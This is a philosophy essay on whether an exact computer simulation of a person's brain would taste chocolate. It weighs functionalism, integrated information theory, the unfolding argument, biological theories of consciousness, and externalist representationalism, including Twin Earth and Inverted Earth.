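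In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers argues that a simulation reproduces a property if the property is an organizational invariant, and otherwise only represents it. An organizational invariant is a property that survives any change to a system that preserves the pattern of causes and effects among its parts. Being a computer is an organizational invariant, so a simulated computer is a computer. Flying is not, because a plane on the ground can have the same pattern as a plane in the air.

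1. Tastes are organizational invariants, as the fading and dancing arguments suggest.
2. A computation can specify the causal organisation of Ada's brain.
3. Any machine that implements this computation has that organisation.
4. So any machine that implements it tastes what Ada tastes.

The second and third steps depend on how Chalmers defines a computation. The definition has the same form as his account of functional organisation, with components S₁ to Sₙ and a rule for each:

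Sᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(S₁(t), …, Sₙ(t), I(t)).

Here I(t) is the input at time t, and the rule fᵢ gives the next state of component i. As before, a machine implements the computation only if its parts correspond to the components and would follow the rules from any state. Chalmers uses several components because a machine with a single label for each overall state could produce the same behaviour without separate parts that affect one another. He says it is natural to require each component to be a distinct physical region of the machine, but he allows alternatives.

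A critic can reject the third step. In Ada's brain, many neurons are active at once, and each acts on its neighbours. In the computer, the numbers that stand for neurons don't act on each other. The processor reads one number, does a calculation and changes another, using the same circuits for every pair of neurons. If the software moves its data around, the region of memory that stands for a particular neuron may change. The timing is different too. A processor that updated a billion neurons a second would need 86 seconds to update all of Ada's once. If each update covered a millisecond of her life, a ten-second bite would take about ten days, and for nearly all of that time any given neuron would be a stored number with nothing happening to it.

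In *The causal topography of cognition*, Harnad (2012) rejects the step outright. He argues that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it, just as it can simulate a furnace without heating anything. Chalmers agrees about the furnace, because heat is not an organizational invariant. The comparison supports Harnad only if there is reason to think taste is like heat in this respect. Integrated information theory provides one, because it ties experience to the physical causes within the hardware.

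Chalmers would reply that the causes in the computer are real, even though they pass through a processor. If the number for one neuron had been different, voltages in the machine would have made the number for the next different too. Signals between Ada's neurons also pass through an intermediary, the chemicals in the gap between them. He calls the demon a "causal facilitator" that ensures the slips depend on one another in the right way.

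Critics who accept that the brain of chips tastes chocolate therefore have to say what goes wrong when the demons merge. If they say that the organisation stays the same but the taste disappears, they reject the principle of organizational invariance and face the fading argument again. Or they could say that merging destroys the organisation, because it matters which physical parts act directly on which. They can then accept the principle and still deny that Sim-Ada tastes anything. But the half-merged system still praises its chocolate, so these critics also have to decide what it tastes and whether it could be wrong about that.

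## Does the taste depend on the machine that runs the simulation?

Because of Chalmers's merging demons, critics need to explain which physical connections matter to a taste, and why. The most detailed answer comes from integrated information theory (IIT), which implies that a brain made of chips might taste chocolate, but that a program simulating the same brain on an ordinary computer would not. Biological theorists point instead to the chemistry and metabolism of living cells. On an intermediate view, Sim-Ada tastes something, but the quality of the taste depends on her hardware.

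### What phi measures

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, begin with experience and ask what a physical system would need to have it. They list five features of experience that they regard as self-evident. An experience exists for its owner, has parts, differs from other possible experiences, forms a unified whole and has definite limits. Unity means, for example, that Ada tastes the sweetness and bitterness of her mouthful in a single experience. Tononi and Koch infer that the physical system must have matching causal features, including parts that affect one another so that the whole does more than the parts could do separately.

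Phi measures how much more. A simplified calculation with two switches, A and B, gives the idea. Each is on or off, and at every tick each copies the other. Anyone who knows the present state of the pair can predict both of the next states, which is two bits of information. Now cut the line from B to A and let a coin toss supply the missing signal. Only B's next state is still predictable, so the cut costs one bit. Cutting the other line also costs one bit. Phi is the cost of the least damaging cut:

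phi = minimum over all cuts of (bits predicted by the intact system − bits predicted by the cut system).

Phi is 1 for these switches. If each switch copied itself instead, cutting between them would make no difference, so phi would be 0 and they would be two separate things. Phi is also 0 if A affects B but B doesn't affect A, because cutting the line from B to A makes no difference. So a system needs feedback for phi to be above 0.

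The real measure considers past states as well as future ones, and what every combination of parts contributes. Its unit is the ibit, or intrinsic bit. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks of six on-off units each. The one whose signals mostly travel forwards has a phi of 0.48 ibits, while the one with dense and varied feedback has 11,452.

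Phi is supposed to measure how much experience a system has, while the detailed pattern of causes and effects within the system is supposed to determine what the experience is like. Suppose one part of a system switches on only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If it is on now, its inputs can't both have been on or both off a moment ago. Every part, and every irreducible combination of parts, constrains the system's past and future in this way. Tononi and Koch identify the experience with the whole structure of constraints, so the tastes of chocolate and vanilla would be structures with different shapes.

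They also hold that where sets of parts overlap, only the set with the highest phi has an experience. When Ada talks to a friend over dessert, their brains affect each other far less than the neurons within each brain do. So on this view Ada and her friend each taste the dessert, but their two brains together don't form a third taster.

Some facts about brains fit the theory well. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people who lose most of it walk unsteadily and slur their speech but don't report any loss of consciousness. Tononi and Koch point out that the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, which would give it a low phi. The cerebral cortex has specialised areas that interact quickly and strongly, which would give it a high phi.

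### Why the transistors count

If engineers could calculate phi for the network of Sim-Ada's simulated neurons, they would get the same number as for Ada. Tononi and Koch call this a simulated value of phi and compare it to the mass of a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. The comparison resembles Searle's storm, but Tononi and Koch also say which property they think is missing and how to measure it.

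The computer is as real as a brain and has its own phi. Finding it would require identifying physical parts that act on one another, such as transistors, and then looking for the grouping and timescale at which phi is highest. This search does not exclude Sim-Ada's neurons by definition. If large groups of transistors acting over milliseconds formed a more irreducible whole than smaller groups acting faster, the large groups would count.

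Tononi and Koch suspect that a digital computer would break up into many tiny systems with very low phi, each operating at the speed of the computer's clock, because each transistor takes signals from only a few others and sends signals to only a few. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) states more firmly that an exact brain simulation on digital hardware would have a phi of about zero. But nobody can yet calculate phi precisely for a realistic brain or computer.

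According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious in the same sense as a human one if its causal structure were similar enough. A brain with one chip for each of Ada's neurons might therefore taste chocolate, as long as the chips acted on one another as her neurons do. On this theory, the taste is lost when a shared processor takes over the work of the separate chips, the step Chalmers compared to merging demons.

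In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan takes IIT to predict that experience would fade gradually during a transfer like Ada's, because phi falls as the computer takes over more neurons. But Tononi and Koch say that if somebody slowly weakened the 200 million fibres that join the halves of a brain, one experience would suddenly become two when the phi of the whole dropped below that of the separate halves. Likewise, the living part of Ada's brain might at some point have a higher phi than the hybrid whole. The replaced neurons would then stop contributing to her experience, and she might stop tasting the chocolate.

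Chalmers's objection that such a break would be arbitrary does not apply here, because comparing two quantities would determine where it occurs. But Ada would still praise chocolate she no longer tasted, so defenders of IIT have to accept that a conscious person could be badly wrong about her own experience.

The best experimental evidence for IIT does not settle whether they are right to accept this. Researchers send a magnetic pulse through the skull and record the brain's electrical response. The response is widespread and varied in conscious people, but local or stereotyped in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in some brain-damaged patients. Tononi and Koch report that an index of how hard the response is to compress fell in everyone tested when they lost consciousness. Unlike phi, this index depends only on the pattern of activity that follows the pulse, so an accurate simulation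 of Ada would get the same score as she does. The results link consciousness in living people to integrated activity, but they do not show that the integration has to be in the hardware.

### Four units and a computer of 117

Findlay and colleagues did the calculation for two systems small enough to analyse completely. One is a network of four on-off units called P, Q, R and S. Fixed rules determine each unit's next state, and the network produces a stream of binary outputs from any starting state. The other is a basic stored-program computer of 117 units, which they programmed to simulate the network.

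The two systems follow rules in different ways. Four on-off units have 16 possible joint states, so a list of the state that follows each one describes everything the network can do. In the network, these rules are in the wiring, and the units directly change one another. A stored-program computer keeps its rules in memory as data, and the same circuits would follow different rules if someone loaded them.

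The computer produces the same outputs as PQRS, but Chandaria and colleagues report that PQRS has a phi of 391.25 ibits and the computer has less than 6. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) explains that the computer as a whole has no phi, because cutting it into parts loses nothing. Some of the parts, such as the clock and the memory registers, have a little phi, and the figure of less than 6 ibits presumably refers to them. Their causal structures are unrelated to PQRS and would be the same if the computer were simulating some other network.

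Findlay and colleagues separate functional from phenomenal equivalence in this way, and they hold that the result does not depend on which function the network performs. If the computer running Sim-Ada is like theirs, its clock may have some minimal experience, but that experience would be the same whether she eats chocolate or a lemon, or if the computer were running tax software instead. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) adds that engineers could still measure how closely the activity inside such a machine follows what is in front of it. For example, they could show that certain numbers in Sim-Ada's memory rise with the cocoa content of her chocolate. According to IIT, this match would have meaning only for the engineers, not for Sim-Ada.

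Functionalists can question whether the two systems are functionally equivalent. Chandaria and colleagues call them only behaviourally equivalent, since they give the same outputs by different procedures. If that is right, the example resembles the giant table of Ada's possible remarks, and a functionalist who cares about inner organisation can accept the result. Albantakis answers this objection in part. She notes that in other toy examples the systems as a whole even go through the same sequence of states, and their phi still differs.

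However, a sequence of overall states does not record which part acted on which, and Chalmers's definition of organisation includes that information. So the two sides agree on more than it seems. Chandaria and colleagues classify IIT as a kind of functionalism in a wide sense because, under IIT, any two systems with the same physical cause-effect structure would have the same experience, whatever their materials. The two sides disagree about whether a number in memory, which affects other numbers only through a processor, can be one of the parts. Kanai and Ma allow registers in a computer to count if they are stable, separate and respond to interference as the original parts would. IIT requires more than that, and the calculation for PQRS shows how much the two standards can differ.

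### Twin Tononi tastes the truth

Shanahan replies to IIT with a thought experiment in which Tononi, a defender of the theory, undergoes a gradual upload like the one Chalmers described, but without knowing it. The connections between his neurons move into the computer too, so the physical feedback disappears. The resulting Twin Tononi behaves exactly like the original and still argues that computer simulations of brains experience nothing.

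Then someone shows the twin an accurate scan of his own head. His neurons are inactive, and a computer is producing everything he says. He can mistakenly reject the scan, admit that he is not conscious or give up his objection to functionalism. But Tononi and Koch call consciousness "the one fact I am absolutely certain of", and the twin will insist on this as firmly as the original does. Shanahan expects him to give up the objection. The real Tononi would then have to tell him that he is wrong to be certain he is conscious.

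Shanahan also imagines turning Tononi into his twin, torturing the twin and then restoring the biological brain. According to IIT, the twin felt nothing, but the restored Tononi remembers agony. Suppose Tononi accepts that this memory is false, and someone offers him $10,000 to repeat the procedure, this time with the memory wiped before his biological brain is restored. If the twin feels nothing, Tononi would earn the money without suffering. Shanahan doubts that even the most committed supporter of IIT would accept, however badly they needed the money.

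A supporter of the theory could refuse the offer without being inconsistent, because someone 95 per cent sure of the theory would still be accepting a one-in-twenty chance of real torture for $10,000. A supporter's answer therefore shows more about their confidence in the theory than about whether it is true.

Shanahan's argument about self-knowledge is harder to answer. He asks how Tononi knows that he is conscious, if being conscious means having high phi. A device could in principle find out by scanning itself and calculating its own phi. A digital version of the device would do the same with its own hardware, get a low number and correctly declare itself unconscious. But Tononi, like other people, says that he is conscious without consulting a scan, and his phi plays no part in explaining why he says so. His twin says the same thing for matching reasons.

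*Only what exists can cause* suggests how a defender of IIT might answer. On that view, PQRS exists as a single thing and can cause things, whereas the computer as a whole is an aggregate and causes nothing beyond what its parts cause. Tononi's experience is the causal structure of his brain, so the experience itself can produce his words even though he never calculates phi. The twin's words come from many separate transistors. But the twin is still just as convinced as Tononi, and Tononi can't tell from the inside which of them he is unless he already trusts the theory.

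### Unrolling the loop

Another objection is that no experiment could support a theory like IIT. Doerig and colleagues published it in 2019 under the name of the unfolding argument. A small system used by Kanai and Ma shows what unfolding is. It has two on-off units, x and y, and an input u, and it follows the rules

x(t + 1) = y(t)

y(t + 1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t),

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is x. If both units start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. Each unit affects the other, so the system contains a loop.

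To unfold it, an engineer builds a new pair of units for every step. Each pair feeds the next, and no signal travels back. Four steps require ten units instead of two. The unfolded version gives the same outputs as the original for every series of inputs up to that length, but its phi is zero because it has no feedback. The same method would work in principle for Ada. If a brain step takes a millisecond, unfolding a ten-second bite would take about 10,000 copies of every neuron in her brain, or 860 trillion units.

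Scientists who study consciousness rely on what people say or which buttons they press. An unfolded Ada would say the same things and press the same buttons, so these results cannot show that the feedback mattered. The blog post *The unfolding argument* (2019) explains that if it did, consciousness would have no effect on behaviour, and science could neither confirm nor refute a theory of this kind. It suggests that brains contain feedback because it is efficient, since a loop can reuse the same parts, much as a loop in a program saves memory.

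Kanai and Ma reply that an experimenter can observe more than inputs and outputs. In the original system, holding y at 0 affects everything that happens afterwards. In the unfolded system, the experimenter would have to hold a separate copy of y at 0 at every step to get the same effect. The experimenter can therefore detect the physical difference by interfering with the systems' parts, even though their inputs and outputs match. Kanai and Ma leave open whether this difference matters to experience.

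Albantakis would judge a theory by how well it explains consciousness in humans, not by how sophisticated machines are. Tononi and Koch would also start with humans. Researchers would first test whether phi collapses when they themselves are under anaesthesia or in dreamless sleep, then test other people and monkeys, and only then extend a successful theory to infants, simulations and other uncertain cases. Scientists do extend theories beyond the cases they can test, but these tests all involve living brains, so they cannot separate phi from everything else that living brains have in common.

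The unfolding argument is also a problem for functionalists who claim that Sim-Ada tastes chocolate and the giant table does not. The table gives the same reports as Ada without having any neurons, real or simulated. If identical reports made it unscientific to ask about feedback, they would also make it unscientific to ask whether a system has Ada's neural organisation. Only a behaviourist can use the argument against IIT without undermining their own position.

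IIT implies that an experience can change even when no neuron's activity does, a consequence that many functionalists can avoid. Tononi and Koch hold that silent neurons can contribute to an experience because they could have fired. If a drug disabled these neurons, they would stop contributing. Suppose this happened to Ada for one second in mid-bite. The rest of her brain would carry on as before, and she would say the same things about the chocolate, but her experience would be different. Chalmers's principle does not imply this, because he claims only that the same organisation gives the same experience, not that every change in organisation changes the experience.

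In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Aaronson objects that IIT would make a simple two-dimensional grid of logic gates conscious, but not a single line of them. Tononi accepted this. Aaronson admired his consistency, but compared him to someone whose theory implies that the Moon is made of peanut butter and who proudly adds that the Earth is made of Nutella. Tononi and Koch had already accepted that a light sensor attached to one bit of memory has a trace of experience. On their view, a large enough grid that does nothing useful would experience more than a machine that can discuss the difference between 70 and 85 per cent cocoa. Many people find this absurd, but anyone who treats that reaction as evidence against IIT should also take seriously the feeling that a computer made of beer cans cannot be thirsty.

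### Does it take meat?

Ned Block, who imagined the nation of neurons, wrote a 2025 article titled *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* Theorists who think consciousness depends on biology disagree about which biological feature it would require and whether anything non-biological could have that feature.

Biopsychism, the strongest view that Chandaria and colleagues describe, holds that all living things feel and nothing else does. In a version by Reber and colleagues, even single cells have a basic sentience, so a bacterium feels something good when it swims towards glucose and something bad when it retreats from a poison. The bacteria in Ada's mouth would then enjoy the chocolate in their own way, while Sim-Ada, who has no living cells, would not enjoy it at all. This view readily explains why Sim-Ada lacks experience, but it is harder to see why Ada has one taste of chocolate instead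 of billions of tiny ones.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, neuroscientist Anil Seth asks whether AI systems could be conscious as well as intelligent. As Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, describe his proposal, the brain constantly predicts the state of the body, including its heart rate, glucose and hormones, just as it predicts what is happening outside the body. Seth's theory is that these predictions, which help to keep the organism alive, are the basis of its conscious experience.

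Chocolate changes Ada's blood sugar as well as having a flavour, and her brain has to prepare her body for that change. The proposal seems best suited to explaining valence, such as why chocolate is so good when she is hungry. But engineers could give Sim-Ada a simulated gut and simulated hormones, and her simulated brain would make the same predictions about them. Seth's view gives reason to doubt Sim-Ada's experience only if the body has to be a real one. Nothing physical depends on how well she regulates her simulated body, since the computer's power supply keeps working even if her simulated blood sugar falls dangerously low.

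*Life as Plasmas* makes this kind of physical risk central to consciousness. A living thing has to keep using energy to stop itself from falling apart, and the paper argues that a conscious system must sustain its own causal powers against this decay. It agrees with IIT that a digital simulation of a brain would not be conscious. But IIT doesn't require a system to resist decay, so a durable silicon brain with the right wiring could meet IIT's criteria for consciousness without being in any danger of falling apart.

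Milinkovic and Aru's proposal, biological computationalism, allows more scope for machines to be conscious. Chandaria and colleagues explain that it relies on two features of living brains. First, processes at different scales are inseparable. A change in a neuron's ion channels can alter the activity of the whole brain, which affects the channels in turn. The need to save energy helps to produce this close coupling. Engineers, by contrast, deliberately keep the levels of a digital computer separate so that a program runs the same way on different chips. Second, brains compute with continuously varying quantities, such as ion flows and electric fields, as well as with separate spikes. Milinkovic and Aru think a machine not made of carbon might be conscious if it computed the way the brain does.

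A molecule-by-molecule simulation of Ada would calculate how her ion channels and her whole brain affect each other. The machine running it would not physically have that coupling, because its chips would still keep their levels separate. So the objection is again that Sim-Ada represents the relevant causes but does not have them, and a functionalist will again ask why representing them in a working machine is not a way of having them.

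The cerebellum is also a problem for biological theories. Its neurons are alive, burn energy and contain ion channels, yet they seem to contribute little or nothing to experience. Under general anaesthesia, Ada would still be alive and regulating much of her body, but she would not taste chocolate on her tongue. So living tissue is not enough for a taste, at least in the ordinary sense of one that somebody can notice and report. It is at most one requirement, and the theorist still has to say how the tissue must be organised.

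### The same chocolate in a different texture

Özkural's *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* defends a position between these views and functionalism. Özkural thinks a brain simulation probably has experience, and considers the possibility that every physical system has some. An accurate simulation preserves what he calls the logical structure of the original experience, the way its elements relate to one another. But the simulation's physical states are different, so its experience has a different texture. He compares this to transferring a 35 mm film to a digital format or imitating an analogue synthesizer with a digital one, which preserves the picture or tune but changes the medium.

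On this view, chocolate and coffee would taste as similar to each other for Sim-Ada as they do for Ada, and bitterness would relate to sweetness in the same way, but all of Sim-Ada's tastes would feel somewhat different from Ada's. This is a milder version of the alien tastes that no questionnaire could detect. Özkural thinks Sim-Ada would not notice the difference either. As in van Heuveln and colleagues' argument about memory, her memories of Ada's old chocolates would have the new feel too.

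Özkural's main argument is that mental states are physical states, so if large physical changes left the mind exactly as it was, mental states could not be physical and dualism would follow. But physicalists can accept that some physical differences do not change an experience. Özkural himself doubts that mitochondria or DNA contribute to human experience, because they do not seem to take a direct part in thinking. A functionalist can use the same test to treat the difference between neurons and silicon as irrelevant, provided the silicon performs the same function.

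But if some physical details do affect the quality of an experience, then whose experience is most like Ada's depends on which details matter. Özkural discusses a hypothesis that experience depends on the neural code, the particular way that neurons represent things in their trains of spikes. These codes differ between people, so chocolate might taste different to Ada's sister, while it would taste the same to Sim-Ada, whose simulated neurons use Ada's own code. If the quality came from chemistry instead, the sister would be the closer match.

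Özkural suggests measuring the resemblance between two systems by the information that their complete physical descriptions share. In algorithmic information theory, K(A) is the length of the shortest program that produces description A, and the shared information is roughly

I(A : B) = K(A) + K(B) − K(A, B).

Two descriptions have a lot in common if knowing one makes the other much shorter to write. No general method can calculate K, so people could only estimate it. A more serious problem is that the measure gives weight to every physical detail, including the colour of the computer's case. Someone would first have to decide which details are relevant to taste, which is the original question.

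The in-between position also gives up more of functionalism than it may seem to. The forum post *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* argues that if the simulation's experience differs from the brain's, the program does not fully determine the experience. A functionalist could still hold that the program determines whether there is a taste and how it relates to other tastes, but something else would have to determine how the taste feels.

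### One computation, two desserts

In *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, Wegloop and Vach reach a more sceptical conclusion without relying on any theory of brains. They call two experiences indistinguishable if a person could not tell them apart, as with eating 100 grams of chocolate and eating 99. They then ask whether a program that behaves exactly like a person must have experiences indistinguishable from that person's.

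Their argument uses a kind of encryption that lets a computer work on a message without decoding it. In a simple scheme, each encrypted bit is a whole number. Someone with the secret key decodes it by dividing the number by the key and checking whether the remainder is even, which stands for 0, or odd, which stands for 1. With the key 5, the numbers 15 and 8 leave remainders of 0 and 3, so they stand for 0 and 1. With the key 7, both leave a remainder of 1, so both stand for 1.

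A computer then adds them to get 23. Dividing by the key 5 leaves 3, which stands for 1, and dividing by the key 7 leaves 2, which stands for 0. Both answers are correct, since 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 and 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The same addition has performed two different calculations, and nothing in it shows which key anyone is using.

Wegloop and Vach extend this to a whole simulated person. They show how to construct an encrypted file that decrypts to one scene with one key and a different scene with another. Suppose that Sim-Ada is given chocolate in one scene and a slice of lemon in the other. The computer runs an encrypted version of her program on the file. Decrypted with the first key, the result shows her praising the chocolate, and with the second, wincing at the lemon. If matching behaviour guaranteed a matching experience, this single run would have to be an experience only of chocolate and also only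 of lemon. They conclude that matching behaviour does not guarantee a matching experience.

They consider the view that the experience depends on how the file was made, so a file encrypted from the chocolate scene gives a taste of chocolate. But an identical file could come from a random number generator, and then there would be no way to tell what experience it produced. They also consider the view that the run contains every experience it could be interpreted as simulating. This removes the contradiction, but they argue that it would mean ordinary physical processes contain huge numbers of experiences.

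The argument works against the claim that behaviour alone determines the taste. Wegloop and Vach think the type of simulation makes no difference, so the argument would also apply to a neuron-level Sim-Ada. Functionalists can reply that the encrypted program may not share her organisation in the required sense. Kanai and Ma require the states of a computation to be real causal divisions in the machine. The circuit that adds 15 and 8 does not respond to whether a number leaves an odd remainder when divided by 5. Only the person with the key groups the numbers that way, much as only Searle groups the molecules in his wall into a copy of WordStar.

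This reply makes the physical causes inside the machine more important than its outputs, which brings functionalists closer to IIT than they may like. Wegloop and Vach themselves leave open that replicating the physical processes in Ada's brain could replicate her taste.

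## Does the taste depend on what the simulated person is in contact with?

Suppose the engineers have built the machine so that its processes match those in Ada's head in whatever way matters. The remaining difference is that cocoa causes Ada's experience and a data structure causes Sim-Ada's. Some well-known theories of experience imply that this difference affects the taste, though most people would guess that it doesn't, since the right stimulation of a brain seems able to stand in for food.

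### What is simulated chocolate?

Chalmers thinks simulated objects are real, though digital. In *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his book on virtual worlds, he bases this on a kind of structuralism. In his view, whether our ordinary statements about the external world are true depends mainly on its causal structure, and a simulation has roughly the same causal structure as the world it simulates. He uses the photon as an example.

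1. Photons are whatever plays the photon role.
2. If we are in a simulation, digital entities play the photon role.
3. So if we are in a simulation, photons are digital entities.

The chocolate role would include melting in the mouth and exciting the right taste cells. In Sim-Ada's world, a set of stored values does this in her simulated mouth. A detailed enough simulation could also include the cocoa beans, the trees and the factory. That could answer the objection that chocolate has to come from cocoa beans, whatever it does in the mouth, which is why carob doesn't count.

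The argument works only if something in the computer fills the role, and there may be no such thing. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *Kant Meets Cyberpunk*, points out that a treasure chest in a virtual world need not correspond to any single object in the machine. The processes behind it might be scattered across many computers, or start only when someone opens the door. If engineers leave out the chocolate and feed the right signals straight into Sim-Ada's simulated nerves, they have made nothing that melts or dissolves, so even Chalmers would find it hard to argue that the computer contains chocolate.

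Champagne (2024), in *The Virtual isn't Real*, argues that no simulated object is real, however convincing. He lists five differences between simulated and real things. Programmers make the regularities of a simulation, whereas scientists discover those of nature. The real world existed before any machine, and it will also outlast them all. Only real food keeps bodies alive. Simulated things are artefacts, so a holographic tiger is a kind of hologram rather than a kind of tiger.

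Several of these could be real differences without affecting the taste. It is hard to see how the age of the universe outside the computer could affect how sweet Sim-Ada's chocolate tastes. The point about food concerns people who plug their living bodies into a virtual world. Champagne remarks that a character who enjoys a virtual steak in the film *The Matrix* gets "the qualia but no calories". Sim-Ada has no living body to feed, and Champagne allows that virtual food can have a taste.

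The difference in regularities matters more, because Champagne takes it to mean that simulated objects don't cause anything. If he is right, simulated chocolate can't cause a taste. He says that when A causes B in the real world, A itself brings B about, whereas in a virtual world a computer produces both and makes it look as though A caused B. He compares this to two houses that each get their electricity from the city and not from each other.

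The comparison suits a video game in which the program draws a punch and then draws the opponent falling over. It suits a detailed simulation less well, because lowering the number for Sim-Ada's sugar would also lower the numbers for her sweet receptors, whereas one house would still have power if the other burned down. Champagne also objects that numbers can't act on one another, but the voltages that store them can. Chalmers defends simulated neurons in the same way.

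### What Sim-Ada means by "chocolate"

Chalmers holds that if he has spent his whole life in a simulation, every flower he has ever called real was digital. Champagne replies that nobody has justified the assumption that he has. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that we are in a simulation. But in the story, Sim-Ada is in a simulation by stipulation, so we can ask what follows about her words.

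The usual model is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that it has a different substance, XYZ, in place of water. Only a chemist could tell the two apart. When people there say "water", they are talking about XYZ, because that is what they have always used the word for. Chalmers thinks the language of a simulated Earth works roughly the same way. If Sim-Ada has lived in the simulation all her life, she learned the word "chocolate" from digital chocolate, and her word refers to that. She is therefore right when she says "this is chocolate", and Ada is also right when she looks at the computer and says there is no chocolate in it, because they mean different things by the word.

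A recent copy is in a different position. Suppose the engineers scan Ada on Monday and start the simulation on Tuesday. The copy's memories of chocolate and her word for it both go back to cocoa. She is like a traveller who has just landed on Twin Earth and asks for a glass of water. On this account her word still refers to cocoa, so she is wrong when she says "this is chocolate", although nothing inside the simulation would show her the mistake. If she stays long enough, her word will come to refer to the simulated kind. Philosophers who accept this kind of account don't say exactly how long that takes.

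None of this yet shows that the chocolate tastes different to her. Ice cream can taste of vanilla with no vanilla pod in it, and the copy could likewise be wrong that she is eating chocolate but right that it tastes of chocolate. To conclude that the taste differs because what she is eating differs, we need a theory that connects the two.

### Could the taste be in the chocolate?

At least one version of representationalism is such a theory. Representationalists hold that what an experience represents determines what it is like. When Ada eats chocolate, her experience represents something in her mouth as sweet and bitter. If a surgeon produced the same experience with nothing in her mouth, it would still represent something there as sweet and bitter.

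We still need to explain why a state of Ada's brain represents one quality and not another. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye look for the answer outside her head. Pautz, in *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, calls theirs a "tracking" account, on which a brain state represents, roughly, the property that causes it in normal conditions. He quotes Tye's summary, "Phenomenal character is in the world." On this view, a taste is a chemical property of food, so to learn what the experience of it essentially is, we should examine the food and not the neurons.

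Pautz (2006) notes in *Sensory Awareness Is not a Wide Physical Relation* that, on theories of this type, two people with identical brains can have different experiences, even under the same laws of nature.

1. What a taste represents fixes its phenomenal character.
2. A taste represents the property that normally causes it.
3. A chemical property of cocoa normally causes Ada's taste.
4. A digital property of stored values normally causes Sim-Ada's.
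5. These are different properties.
6. So Sim-Ada's taste differs from Ada's, even if everything inside them matches.

Sim-Ada would still call the taste rich and bitter, and nobody could find the difference by questioning her. The theory doesn't specify what her taste would be like, except that it would be a taste of that digital property.

This result doesn't depend on Sim-Ada running on silicon. By the same reasoning, if a computer had fed signals to a living woman's nerves since birth, her taste would also differ from Ada's, because she would never have been in contact with cocoa. And if sensors had always supplied Sim-Ada's simulated tongue with readings from real chocolate, she would taste what Ada tastes.

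A representationalist can avoid the conclusion by tying the taste to a different kind of content. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers says that spatial experience has three kinds of content at once. Taste might have three corresponding kinds. The first, which he calls Edenic content, would present sweetness as a simple quality spread through the chocolate, as it seemed to be before anyone knew any chemistry. The second, functional content, would describe sweetness as whatever plays a certain role, such as causing sweet experiences. The third would be the property that actually plays this role, which is chemical for Ada and digital for Sim-Ada.

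Only the third differs between real and simulated chocolate. Neither has Edenic sweetness, if Chalmers's treatment of colour also applies to taste. He thinks science showed long ago that apples don't have the simple redness they seem to have, but that they are still red in the ordinary sense. The surprising result therefore needs both representationalism and the claim that the property outside the head that happens to fill the role is what gives a taste its character.

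### Inverted Earth

The best-known argument against that claim is about colour. In *Inverted Earth*, Block (1990) describes a planet where the sky is yellow and the grass is red, but people call the sky "blue" and the grass "green". Scientists drug a traveller, put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes and leave her on the planet in place of her counterpart. The lenses cancel out the strange colours, so when she wakes up everything looks normal.

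A tracking theorist should say that after she has spent enough years on the planet, her experience of the sky represents yellow, because yellow skies now normally cause it. Block argues that the sky still looks to her the way it always did. If both are right, what an experience represents does not determine what it is like.

The recent copy of Ada would be in the same position after fifty years in the simulation. Her simulated mouth acts like the lenses, turning digital chocolate into the signals that cocoa used to cause. By the end, a digital property normally causes her taste. Block would say that the chocolate tastes the same on her last day as on her first, and it is hard to imagine the copy disagreeing.

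Dretske can accept this. As Bartlett explains in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, Dretske thinks that an experience represents what natural selection designed the sensory system to indicate. Moving to another planet doesn't change what the traveller's ancestors evolved to see. The copy's taste system has the same design as Ada's, so if it also inherits the same purpose, the copy tastes what Ada tastes however long she stays. The answer is less clear for a lifelong Sim-Ada whom engineers made from scratch, since she has no ancestors who evolved to taste anything.

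In another reply, Tye and William Lycan suggested that the traveller's experiences do change but her memories change with them. She remembers the sky as having been the colour she calls "blue", but that memory now represents yellow too, so she notices no difference. Van Heuveln and colleagues used a similar idea about memory to explain how Ada could miss a switch from chocolate to vanilla.

Block complained that this assumes the theory it is supposed to defend, and Tye and Lycan replied that he was assuming its opposite. Bartlett sides with Block. He points out that Gilbert Harman invented Inverted Earth in 1982 to illustrate the externalist view, much as Putnam used Twin Earth to make his view of meaning plausible. Externalists therefore still need to give a reason to believe that the traveller's experience changes, beyond explaining why she wouldn't notice if it did.

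Halfway through her fifty years, would the copy's chocolate have the old taste, the new one or a blend of the two? Tye found no good answer to the same question about colours and moved to a position closer to Dretske's, on which the traveller's experience stays the same.

Pautz also thinks the tracking view is false, but he doesn't think Inverted Earth shows it. In presenting the case, Block assumes that the brain alone determines what an experience is like, which externalists deny. Bartlett answers that the case can be described without that assumption, and that the traveller's failure to notice anything supports Block independently. Her failure to notice gives Block some support, but less than it would if externalists had predicted that she would notice.

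### Spearmint and caraway

Pautz prefers laboratory evidence. He argues that tastes and smells correlate poorly with the chemicals that cause them and much better with activity in the nervous system.

His clearest example, in *Naïve Realism v Representationalism*, is carvone, a molecule with two mirror-image forms. One smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. Externalists can say that they smell different because they are different molecules. But other mirror-image pairs smell alike, and nothing in the chemistry predicts which pairs will smell different. Sometimes a higher concentration of a substance also changes what it smells of, not just how strong it smells. Brain activity matches experience more closely, in that smells people find similar go with similar patterns of activity.

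Taste shows the same mismatch. In *A Simple View of Consciousness*, Pautz reports that perceived sweetness rises in proportion to the neural response, but not to the chemical stimulus. Two tastes also seem more alike when they produce more similar patterns of activity across the nerve fibres.

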